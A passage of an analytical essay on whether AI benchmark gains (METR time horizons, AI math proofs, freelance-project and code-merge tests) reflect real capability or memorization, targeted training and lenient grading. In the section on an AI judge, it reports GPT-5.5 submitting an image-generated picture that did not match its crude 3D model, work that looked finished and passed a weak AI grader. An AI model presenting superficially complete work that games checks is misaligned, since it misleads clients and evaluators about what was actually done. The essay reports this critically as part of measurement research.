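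Some of the evidence suggests that AI proofs reuse known arguments and methods. In August, *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reported that two mathematicians had recognised their own arguments, uncited, in OpenAI's proofs. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP ends with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen) describes a proof that starts where Yuen's 2016 paper stopped and gets further with methods probably familiar to specialists in another field.

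But Yuen had given the same problem to GPT-5.5 a month earlier, and it made little progress. Most of the relevant literature was presumably in both models' training data, so a larger store of memorized text is not the obvious explanation for the difference. The stronger system was better at finding the right pieces and fitting them together, or it worked on the problem for longer.

Other proofs contain parts that nobody had published. One concerns the number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four colours are not enough. OpenAI's model proved that five are not enough either. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) reports having expected the model to have searched for a bigger network.

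The proof showed that any five-colouring could be turned into a better-behaved kind, called weak measurable, and that no weak measurable five-colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings for decades, but using a weaker version to settle the question for all colourings was new. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that the proof of the unique games conjecture, a long-standing problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, relies on "a completely new bizarre code".

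These inventions have precedents, but so do nearly all human proofs. If a critic counts every recombination of earlier ideas as retrieval, the word no longer distinguishes memory from ability, and it gives a forecaster no reason to expect progress to stop.

The approximate-retrieval view is useful only if it implies that models won't do some specific thing. Fortnow comes close to naming one in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicting that the P versus NP problem needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. The problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. An AI proof built on a new technique would be strong evidence against the view, but AI's failure to find a proof would show little, because people have failed too.

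A fairer test would use theorems that people proved after a model's training data ended. Experts would sort them by whether the published proof needed a new technique, and the model would try to prove them without seeing the papers. If models can only recombine known techniques, their success rate on the theorems that needed new ones should stay close to zero across model generations, even as it rises on the others. If they can also invent techniques, both rates should rise. A model might use known techniques to prove a theorem for which people used a new one, so the experts would also have to read its successful proofs.

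Even if the results of this test supported the critics, the discount would apply only to milestones that depend on new techniques. Much of engineering and AI research consists of getting known methods to work together.

### Why checkable answers are a special case

Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can recognize a correct proof. A developer can then make many attempts and keep only the one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

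$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a proof, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. OpenAI used a similar approach for one of its proofs, prompting the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents, according to Scientific American. If the developer can't tell good attempts from bad ones, it has to pick one blindly, and the chance of success falls back to 1%. Checkable answers are also easier to train on.

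Lean accepted the October proof of the unique games conjecture, but Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and scattered key claims. Lean can't check for such problems. Fortnow replies in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that early human drafts are often bad too, and that Claude already writes up such results better than OpenAI's model does. Clear writing may therefore be only a little behind theorem proving, but the number of theorems proved doesn't measure it.

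Forecasting is an intermediate case, and it counts against the idea that AI succeeds only when its answers can be checked immediately. A bot has to commit to a forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so it can't try 300 forecasts and keep the one that comes true. The best bots now do this about as well as a team of professionals. Still, each forecast can be scored within months, and bots can practice on thousands of past questions with known outcomes. A decision about which line of research to fund may take ten years to evaluate, and by then nobody can say what the alternative would have produced.

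## The METR time horizon trend and how exposed it is

METR's time horizon influences current AI forecasts more than any other benchmark trend. METR has built it mostly from tasks that a program can score, which are also the easiest tasks for AI companies to train on. Inflation could enter more easily at some steps of the method than at others.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon as a way to express AI ability in human terms. METR first recruits professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on tasks such as implementing a function or training a classifier. Nguyen and Fithian report that people typically make about four attempts at each task.

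METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours, while an ordinary average would give 2.3 hours. METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher overall. METR had no usable human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in the second version of the suite, sometimes because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

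AI agents then get the same instructions. METR runs each agent several times and records only whether it succeeded, so the agent's own speed doesn't count. A 12-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, not that it can work alone for 12 hours. The model will often finish much sooner.

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success $p$ to the human length $t$ of the task:

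$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

If $t$ is in hours, $a$ is the log-odds of success on a one-hour task, and $b$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At 50% the left side is zero, and at 80% it is $\ln 4$, so the two horizons are

$$h_{50} = 2^{\,a/b}, \qquad h_{80} = 2^{\,(a-\ln 4)/b}$$

The best public models of early 2026 have estimated time horizons of 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%, which correspond to an $a$ of about 1.66 and a $b$ of about 0.46. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than a one-hour task, so the log-odds of success are 1.66 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.74, a 68% chance. On a 24-hour task the chance is 39%.

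The 80% horizon is less trustworthy than the 50% one. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. As METR points out, a model that improves on tasks it solves 20% of the time can get a shorter 80% horizon as a result. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

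The last step is to plot the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fit a straight line through the frontier models. If $\log_2 h$ rises by $s$ a month, the horizon doubles every $1/s$ months. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year, and with one of 3.6 months it grows tenfold. The method estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, so it does not force the growth to be exponential.

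### How much leaked solutions could add

Only about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions, which limits how much leaks can inflate the horizon. The share in METR's own suite may differ, because the original suite used only some of HCAST.

Suppose a model has memorized every public solution, and that public solutions are equally common at every task length. If the model could work out a share $q$ of the tasks of a given length unaided, its measured success rate is

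$$p = 0.34 + 0.66\,q$$

The measured rate reaches 50% when $q$ is only 24%. On the early-2026 curve, tasks with a 24% success rate are about 5.5 times as long as tasks with a 50% success rate, so a model with a measured horizon of 12 hours would have a true horizon of 2.2 hours. Correcting for this would delay a forecast by about nine months at the current pace, if the forecaster set the target in real working time.

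Even this extreme case adds only a one-time 2.5 doublings. If models had gone from memorizing none of the leaked tasks in early 2025 to all of them now, leaks would account for 44% of the doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes and today's horizon of about a work week, and 15% of the doublings since GPT-2.

METR's own check suggests a much smaller effect. Apart from Claude Opus 4.6, most models' horizons changed by no more than 10% when METR excluded the public tasks, and a 10% cut equals about two weeks of progress on the current trend.

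The pattern of Opus 4.6's successes doesn't look much like recitation either. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a member of METR's staff, reports that of 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. A model that had memorized the solutions should succeed more consistently. This is weak evidence, though, since a long task gives an agent many chances to make mistakes even when it knows the answer.

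### Too few long tasks

METR's suite has always had too few difficult tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the later expansion of the suite, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives the number of AI runs and task families (groups of closely related tasks).

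| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2025 | January 2026 |
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Task families | 50 | 79 |
| AI runs in the public data | 41,629 | 24,008 |

The data contain less information than the number of runs suggests. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, a model's repeated attempts at a task should all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%. A model with a 12-hour horizon tends to solve some 12-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having an even chance on each. Repeating the runs therefore adds little, and the horizon estimate depends on which tasks METR happened to include.

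In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models and noted that solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. If those 14 tasks alone determined the horizon and a model solved seven of them, the curve above implies that solving one more would multiply its horizon by roughly 1.5, and solving two more would multiply it by roughly 2.4. With 31 tasks, two extra successes would multiply it by about 1.5. The true effect is smaller because METR fits the curve to all the tasks together.

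This shortage widens METR's error bars. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The expansion narrowed the intervals, but by February 2026 the larger suite was nearly saturated too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that the results depend more on analysis choices as the suite saturates.

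A shortage of tasks alone makes the horizon estimate noisy. If developers train their models for the particular kinds of task that fill the gap, the shortage also inflates the estimate by a growing amount.

### Training for the kind of work METR tests

Besides cybersecurity contests, the tasks in that range were mostly machine-learning projects. *How to game the METR plot* reports that OpenAI has openly said it trains its Codex models for both kinds of task, and that any developer can buy more such tasks from data vendors. The post argues that the chart measures what companies are already working on, so the trend is unlikely to hold for other work.

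METR's check on public tasks can't settle this objection, because practice on thousands of security contests also helps with a private one.

Defenders of the trend sometimes reply that horizons on other benchmarks have grown similarly. In an exchange in Transformer, an AI news site, a critic of the graph answers that those benchmarks aren't independent evidence. The critic says that for many of them, annotators guessed how long the tasks take people, that the tasks are no more realistic than METR's, and that the leading companies train heavily for all of them. The critic has a point, since agreement between trends is good evidence against a mistake only METR made, such as an error in its human completion times, but not against inflation that all the benchmarks share.

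METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its method, written by one of the original paper's main authors, acknowledges that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. Compared with horizons for software tasks, they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer visually. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed. The price should roughly track the hours of work, and the note's author still doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

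METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes a job hard. They are self-contained, so they don't require knowledge of an existing codebase, and none involves interacting with a person. Most projects that last for months require people to work together.

The note also mentions a selection problem unrelated to memorization, so searching the training data would not reveal it. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, though it tries to make them equally fair to people and machines. If testers keep adding the long tasks that look nearest to AI's reach, the measured horizon will grow faster than it would on long tasks chosen at random.

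METR still defends the slope, and considers the long-run doubling time of six to seven months, and the date when the trend reaches a horizon of one working month, more important than any single model's horizon. The long record protects the slope well against errors in timing. How well it protects against the effects of training depends on when that training began, and companies have trained models heavily on automatically graded tasks only since the first reasoning models.

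### Reanalyses of the level and the slope

Two independent reanalyses support METR on the narrower point. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human completion times can more than double or halve a horizon but change the doubling time by less than 10%.

The largest single correction supports shorter timelines. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. But a failed attempt can mean the task takes longer than the recorded time. When ErnestScribbler counted the failures, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. At the current pace, this would bring a forecast forward by one to two months if the target stayed the same.

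Nguyen and Fithian changed the curve instead of the human times, to allow for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Their corrections matter most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4. For the strongest models, their curves are nearly the same as METR's, so the flat stretch distorts the trend's past much more than its current level.

They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996), and better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore work better as a measure of general ability on these tasks than of human time. This matters little to a forecaster who uses only the slope, but predicting when models will reach a horizon of, say, a working year requires the hours to be accurate.

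The only bias ErnestScribbler could not test is that stronger programmers may have worked on the harder tasks. If they did, the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

Both reanalyses take the record of AI successes as given, which is a more serious gap for the present question. ErnestScribbler varied the human times. Nguyen and Fithian varied the shape of the curve, and explicitly assumed that the tasks represent real work and that human time is meaningful and well measured. If a model passed a task because it had trained on a near-copy, both analyses would count that as ability. The doubling time is therefore robust to errors in human timing, but neither analysis shows that it is robust to contamination or targeted training.

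The shape of the past trend also can't show where it is going. Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data, and all four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. A trend steepened by inflation that will soon run out could look the same so far as one that reflects steady progress.

### What the November 2026 update adds

Only new tasks can show whether the successes are inflated, and METR added some in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks should take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and that others are more open-ended. The week-long horizon for GPT-6 Astra and the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports both come from this updated suite.

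The trend did not slow. Moss had found a doubling time of about four months on the previous suite, so the new estimate is, if anything, slightly faster. The January expansion had a similar result. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that release, notes that METR estimated much faster progress after it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

If memorized solutions to old tasks had been driving the growth, models should have fallen below the trend on new tasks. Suppose leaked solutions had produced half of the growth since early 2025. Today's best model would then have a true horizon of about 6 hours, and on the early-2026 curve it would complete only 22% of new 40-hour tasks instead of half. METR instead reported a horizon of about a work week, so leaks probably account for well under half of the recent slope.

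A smaller effect could remain because METR added the new tasks to its existing suite, so the estimate may still depend partly on old tasks that models could have seen. The new tasks also include longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian put the longest tasks in the previous suite at about 30 hours, too short to measure a 40-hour horizon well. Adding longer tasks would make the trend steeper while fresh tasks made it flatter, so the two effects could partly cancel. Fitting a trend to the new tasks alone, with older models tested on them too, would separate the two effects.

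The estimated lengths of the new tasks are a bigger weakness in the trend than leaks. Few people will spend weeks on a test, so METR has to estimate many of the human completion times. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and an appendix on how they estimated difficulty, and the results depend heavily on those estimates. The time horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 hours for Astra in September, which is 1.7 doublings, or one every four months. If METR had overstated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, one of those 1.7 doublings would not be real. The same error would hardly affect the trend measured since GPT-2. A forecaster worried about the new tasks should therefore use a longer stretch of the trend, even though it includes a period when progress was slower.

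Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that there is no reason why longer tasks should follow the pattern of shorter ones. Difficulty might rise steeply beyond 30 hours or hardly at all. One update is too little evidence to tell which, especially when so few models have long horizons. In the Time Horizon 1.1 data, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* counts only ten models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes.

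The update provides little evidence about how much training on the same kind of task raises scores, because a company's models that have trained on thousands of automatically graded coding tasks will do well on the next batch too. This limitation matters less for forecasting a milestone such as the Automated Coder than for forecasting transformative AI in general.

### Where the models did worse

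METR also tested work that depends more on judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Accounts of the evaluation-design results differ slightly. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Either way, the best models are close to the minimum standard on evaluation design, while on programming tasks they manage about a week's work.

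MIT Technology Review attributes this to the speed of feedback, since a program can grade code in seconds but nobody can quickly tell whether a new research direction was a good choice.

Memorization doesn't explain the difference nearly as well. Neither a useful new evaluation nor the proof of an open conjecture can be in the training data, yet AI systems have produced many such proofs this year. Models do well on new problems when a computer can check the answer and worse when an expert has to judge it. This is a reason for forecasters to treat research judgment as a separate ability with its own timeline, but not a reason to shorten the programming time horizon.

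Nobody can yet put dates on that timetable. Grades from human judges rose from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year, but two grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. A forecaster whose milestone requires good research judgment therefore has to guess how far AI's research judgment lags behind its programming, and that guess could easily move the date by more than any of the corrections for leaked solutions.

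## Whether higher scores mean better results on real work

A benchmark score can misrepresent performance on real work in its level, its slope or both. The level is right if a model that scores 60% on a set of software issues would resolve about 60% of the issues a real project receives. The slope is right if performance on real work rises as much as the score does, even if it stays below the score. An error in the level, like constant inflation, changes a forecast date only if the forecast's target comes from outside the benchmark.

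Tests on real work show that benchmark scores greatly overstate how well AI does such work. It is much less clear from these tests whether benchmarks also overstate how fast AI is improving, and scores on the broadest test have lately risen at least as fast as scores on most ordinary benchmarks.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished product, such as a floor plan, an animated advertisement or a 3D model of a ring. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compare the AI agent's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good. The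 automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Memorization can add little to this score, because the researchers keep 230 of the projects private and nobody can find the briefs by searching the web. An agent also can't pass just by satisfying a weak automatic test, since a person checks the files.

Manus, the best of the first agents, completed 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failures were basic. One agent, for example, delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%.

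Scores have since risen quickly. The table combines the first result with those in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Agent or model | Automation rate (%) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5 | −3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | −2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 15.8 | −1.7 |
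| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9 | −1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 | −1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3 | −0.4 |

Better software around the models produced part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. For the tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a graphics processor when the task needed one. It also added a second agent that criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised the work until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which cost more per token. Nobody has measured how much these changes added, so we don't know how much of the rise came from better models.

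The Fable 5 result was also incomplete at first. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls interrupted the run after 218 of the 240 projects, when the score was 16.1%. If the model had failed all 22 missing projects, it would still have scored 14.6%. The current score of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so the testers have probably finished the run.

These results are strong evidence against taking scores from other tests at face value. GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a work week on METR's tasks. On METR's early-2026 curve, that would give it about a 70% chance of completing an 11.5-hour task, but it completed 21% of the freelance projects.

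Much of that difference probably comes from the kind of work, since METR tests mainly software tasks and the freelance projects include a lot of design, video and audio. The Center for AI Safety found that models are no less likely to succeed on the freelance projects that take people longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. So even an accurate time horizon for software can't be applied to freelance work.

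### An AI judge that made progress look too fast

The same testers also built an automated judge, an AI agent that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. Its results show how a trend can become too steep even when no answers have leaked. The testers tuned the judge on four earlier models until it accepted about the same share of their projects as people had, 3.3%. Then they gave it work from two newer models.

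| Model | Accepted by people (%) | Accepted by the AI judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3 | about 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 18.8 |

The judge ranked the models almost correctly, but its scores showed gains of about 1.9 in log-odds for both new models, while the true gains were 0.7 and 1.0. If a forecaster had relied on the judge, half to two thirds of the growth in their trend would have been inflation ($f$ between 0.5 and 0.65).

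The newer models were better at producing work that looks finished. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture of a bathroom. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the picture did not show the 3D model. Anyone who opened the 3D model would have noticed, but the AI judge was poor at operating that kind of software. The size of the effect is uncertain because people accepted only about 15 of GPT-5.5's projects and 20 of Opus 4.8's. Any grader that checks less than a client would, not just an AI judge, can become more generous as models get better at what it does check.

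### Work at one research organisation

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 of its own staff's tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Meeting 65% of the criteria is not the same as doing 65% of the job, because an editor can't publish an article that meets only two thirds of the requirements.

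A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these newer models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although they had the two highest scores on its capability index. Again, the scores overstated how well the models do real work, or at least a top score on the index doesn't imply that a model can meet the standard for an employee.

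There is some sign of improvement over time. When the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over several of his own tasks in February, AI failed all of them. But that attempt used different tasks and a different grading method, so the two results can't establish a trend.

### Code that maintainers would accept

For coding benchmarks, researchers can check whether the level of the scores reflects real work by asking software maintainers whether they would use the AI's fixes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study in which four maintainers of three Python projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed fixes for 95 of the benchmark's issues. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change, and merging it adds it to the software.) The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether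 a person or an AI had written each fix.

Maintainers' judgments vary, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had merged all of these, yet the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. The adjusted merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), so the level claim clearly fails here.

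The evidence for a difference in slope is weaker. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Without the 68% adjustment, the difference was 15.5 points. These two differences imply that the test score rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted merge rate by about 18, so about a third of the rise in the test score was not matched by the merge rate. In log-odds, the unmatched share is closer to a fifth, because the merge rate started lower, where each point is a larger change in log-odds.

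A forecaster shouldn't rely on either fraction. When METR kept only the models that had set records on release, the difference in slope shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

The study was also stricter than a workplace would be, because the agents got one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a rejected fix. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems and does not claim that models are incapable of writing acceptable code. However, it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, even though real projects often require tests.

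The maintainers' reasons for rejecting fixes changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but more of its passing fixes failed to do what the issue asked. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher, although many fixes that would earlier have failed the tests now fell short only in code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. In this small sample, the merge rate seems to follow test scores with a delay. If that is the usual pattern, a forecaster can infer little about the merge rate's long-run slope from a temporary slowdown.

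Newer models need a harder test, and *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the coding company Cognition. It grades AI-written code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also listed the faults that would make them refuse a change, and a solution with any of these faults scores zero. The grader runs tests and checks that the change touches only the necessary files. It also runs the AI's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there has not detected the problem.

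In one task, the agent has to route every warning message in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output was correct and the code would have passed ordinary tests, but the maintainer would have rejected it because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

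In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%. It scored 51.8% on the full set and 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Inflation in the older benchmark probably doesn't explain most of this difference, since Cognition chose harder tasks and gave shorter instructions for FrontierCode. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which reviews a later version, says there is too little information to judge the benchmark's quality. An AI grades some of FrontierCode's quality criteria, and the freelance results show that such graders can become too lenient with newer models.

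### The slopes over the same months

Anthropic reports scores for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on the freelance projects, FrontierCode 2.0 and many other benchmarks, so readers can compare the gains between the two models across benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Fable 5.1 (%) | Fable 5.2 (%) | Gain (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | freelance projects | 17.9 | 41.3 | 1.2 |
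| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific research | 52.6 | 74.6 | 1.0 |
| AutomationBench | business workflows | 31.4 | 51.4 | 0.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | mergeable code | 32.4 | 49.1 | 0.7 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | coding | 56.3 | 69.9 | 0.6 |
| OSWorld 2.1 | operating a computer | 83.5 | 89.3 | 0.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 65.6 | 74.2 | 0.4 |
| AA-Briefcase | knowledge work | 61.5 | 66.1 | 0.2 |

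The Remote Labor Index is at the top of this table, and the benchmark for mergeable code gained slightly more than the other coding benchmark. If benchmark scores were rising faster than performance on real work, the Remote Labor Index should be near the bottom. With 240 projects, each automation rate has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points, so chance can't explain a rise of 23 points. Greater effort doesn't explain it either, because Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 on the freelance projects at "high" effort and most of the other models at their highest setting.

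The gains also depend on how widely each benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, as in the earlier comparisons of slopes. Nobody has estimated that variation for the freelance projects.

AA-Briefcase, at the bottom, is also meant to represent office work. Claude Opus 5.5 slightly beats Fable 5.2 in head-to-head comparisons on it, but Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many freelance projects. So no single slope relates benchmark scores to results on real work, and the relationship depends partly on whose work a forecaster has in mind.

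The results were similar for the earlier step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. Fable 5 gained 0.7 in log-odds on the freelance projects, about the same as on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. However, it had three times the budget on the freelance projects, and it gained much less on Senior SWE-Bench.

Epoch AI's capability index allows a comparison over a longer period. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and completed 1.7% of the freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra scores 166, as Lee reports, and completed 20.8%. Fable 5.2 scores 174 and completed 41.3%. Each index point corresponded to a gain of about 0.17 in the log-odds of completing a project between GPT-5 and Astra, and 0.12 between Astra and Fable 5.2. An index point may therefore correspond to a slightly smaller gain on real work than it used to, but the difference is well within the error. GPT-5's completion rate rests on four successful projects,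 and better agent software helped the models tested after it.

This check can detect inflation only if its share of the index's growth changed. If inflation had made up a quarter of every gain from the start, each point would have corresponded to the same amount of real work in both periods, and the ratio would look just as steady.

A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by extrapolating the freelance results directly. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the automation rate rose by 1.3 in log-odds in five months. At that pace it would reach 90% in about ten more months, in the autumn of 2027. That would still fall well short of automating remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require teamwork or contact with the client, and work whose results take time to appear. Developers also now advertise their scores on this test, which gives them a reason to train on freelance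 projects. That would be training on the test task, although people would clearly pay for the skill.

### How much faster developers work

Graded projects measure what AI can do alone. Most people use it as an assistant, and these projects don't measure how much more people get done with its help.

In the best-known trial, run in early 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Developers took 19% longer with AI. This was a large surprise, including to METR, because leading models could already resolve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR later suggested that the merge study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, since developers would have had to repair or reject many fixes that pass tests.

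METR's February 2026 update estimated that AI sped developers up by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, so the measured effect had changed from a slowdown to a speed-up within about a year. METR thinks the true speed-up was larger, because some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot and did not want to work without it.

A made-up example shows how strong that effect could be. A developer has ten one-hour tasks. AI cuts five of them to 20 minutes each and makes no difference to the other five. The work then takes 6 hours and 40 minutes instead of ten hours, a speed-up of 1.5 times. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the measured speed-up is only about 1.1 times.

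Many developers also now run several AI agents at once. A task may then take as long as before, or longer, while the developer finishes two others in the same time. Timing each task separately misses this gain, and METR no longer considers the method reliable.

Results in the trials moved in the same direction as benchmark scores. The trials can't show whether the two rose at the same rate, because the second measurement is a lower estimate whose accuracy is unknown. The 1.04 is not evidence that higher scores don't reflect better results on real work.

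### From more code to finished software

Two studies from 2026 measured output instead of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

That is good evidence that the extra code was not mostly broken, but it is less clear that the firm got twice as much software. Developers told to double the number of changes they make can split the same work into smaller ones, and a mediocre change often stays because removing it is more trouble than leaving it.

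The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that much more of the gain from AI was lost between writing code and releasing software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, and downloads did not rise to match the extra releases.

This gap doesn't require any inflation in the models' coding scores. Suppose that writing code takes a share $c$ of the work behind a release, and AI makes it $s$ times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then speed up by

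$$\frac{1}{(1-c)+c/s}$$

A 180% increase makes $s$ equal to 2.8. If $c$ is 36%, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.3, which matches the 30% increase the economists observed. At that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%. The 36% is only an illustration, because 180% is the top of the economists' range, but it is a believable share for coding in a job that also includes deciding what to build, reviewing changes and testing them with users.

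The signals from the wider economy are weaker still. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. That share wouldn't change if a small effect at one of those companies became a large one. Even so, the lack of change is hard to reconcile with the idea that each jump in benchmark scores quickly changes how businesses perform.

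The revenue of AI companies, by contrast, suggests that their products are getting better at real work. Turing Post reports that Cognition's annualized revenue rose from $492 million in May 2026 to more than $1 billion in September. Customers presumably pay for a coding agent because they find it useful, and memorized test answers can't fool them for long. But Cognition is only one company, which investors picked out for its growth, and revenue can also rise because more customers are trying a product, even if it hasn't become more capable.

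### Where the gap comes from

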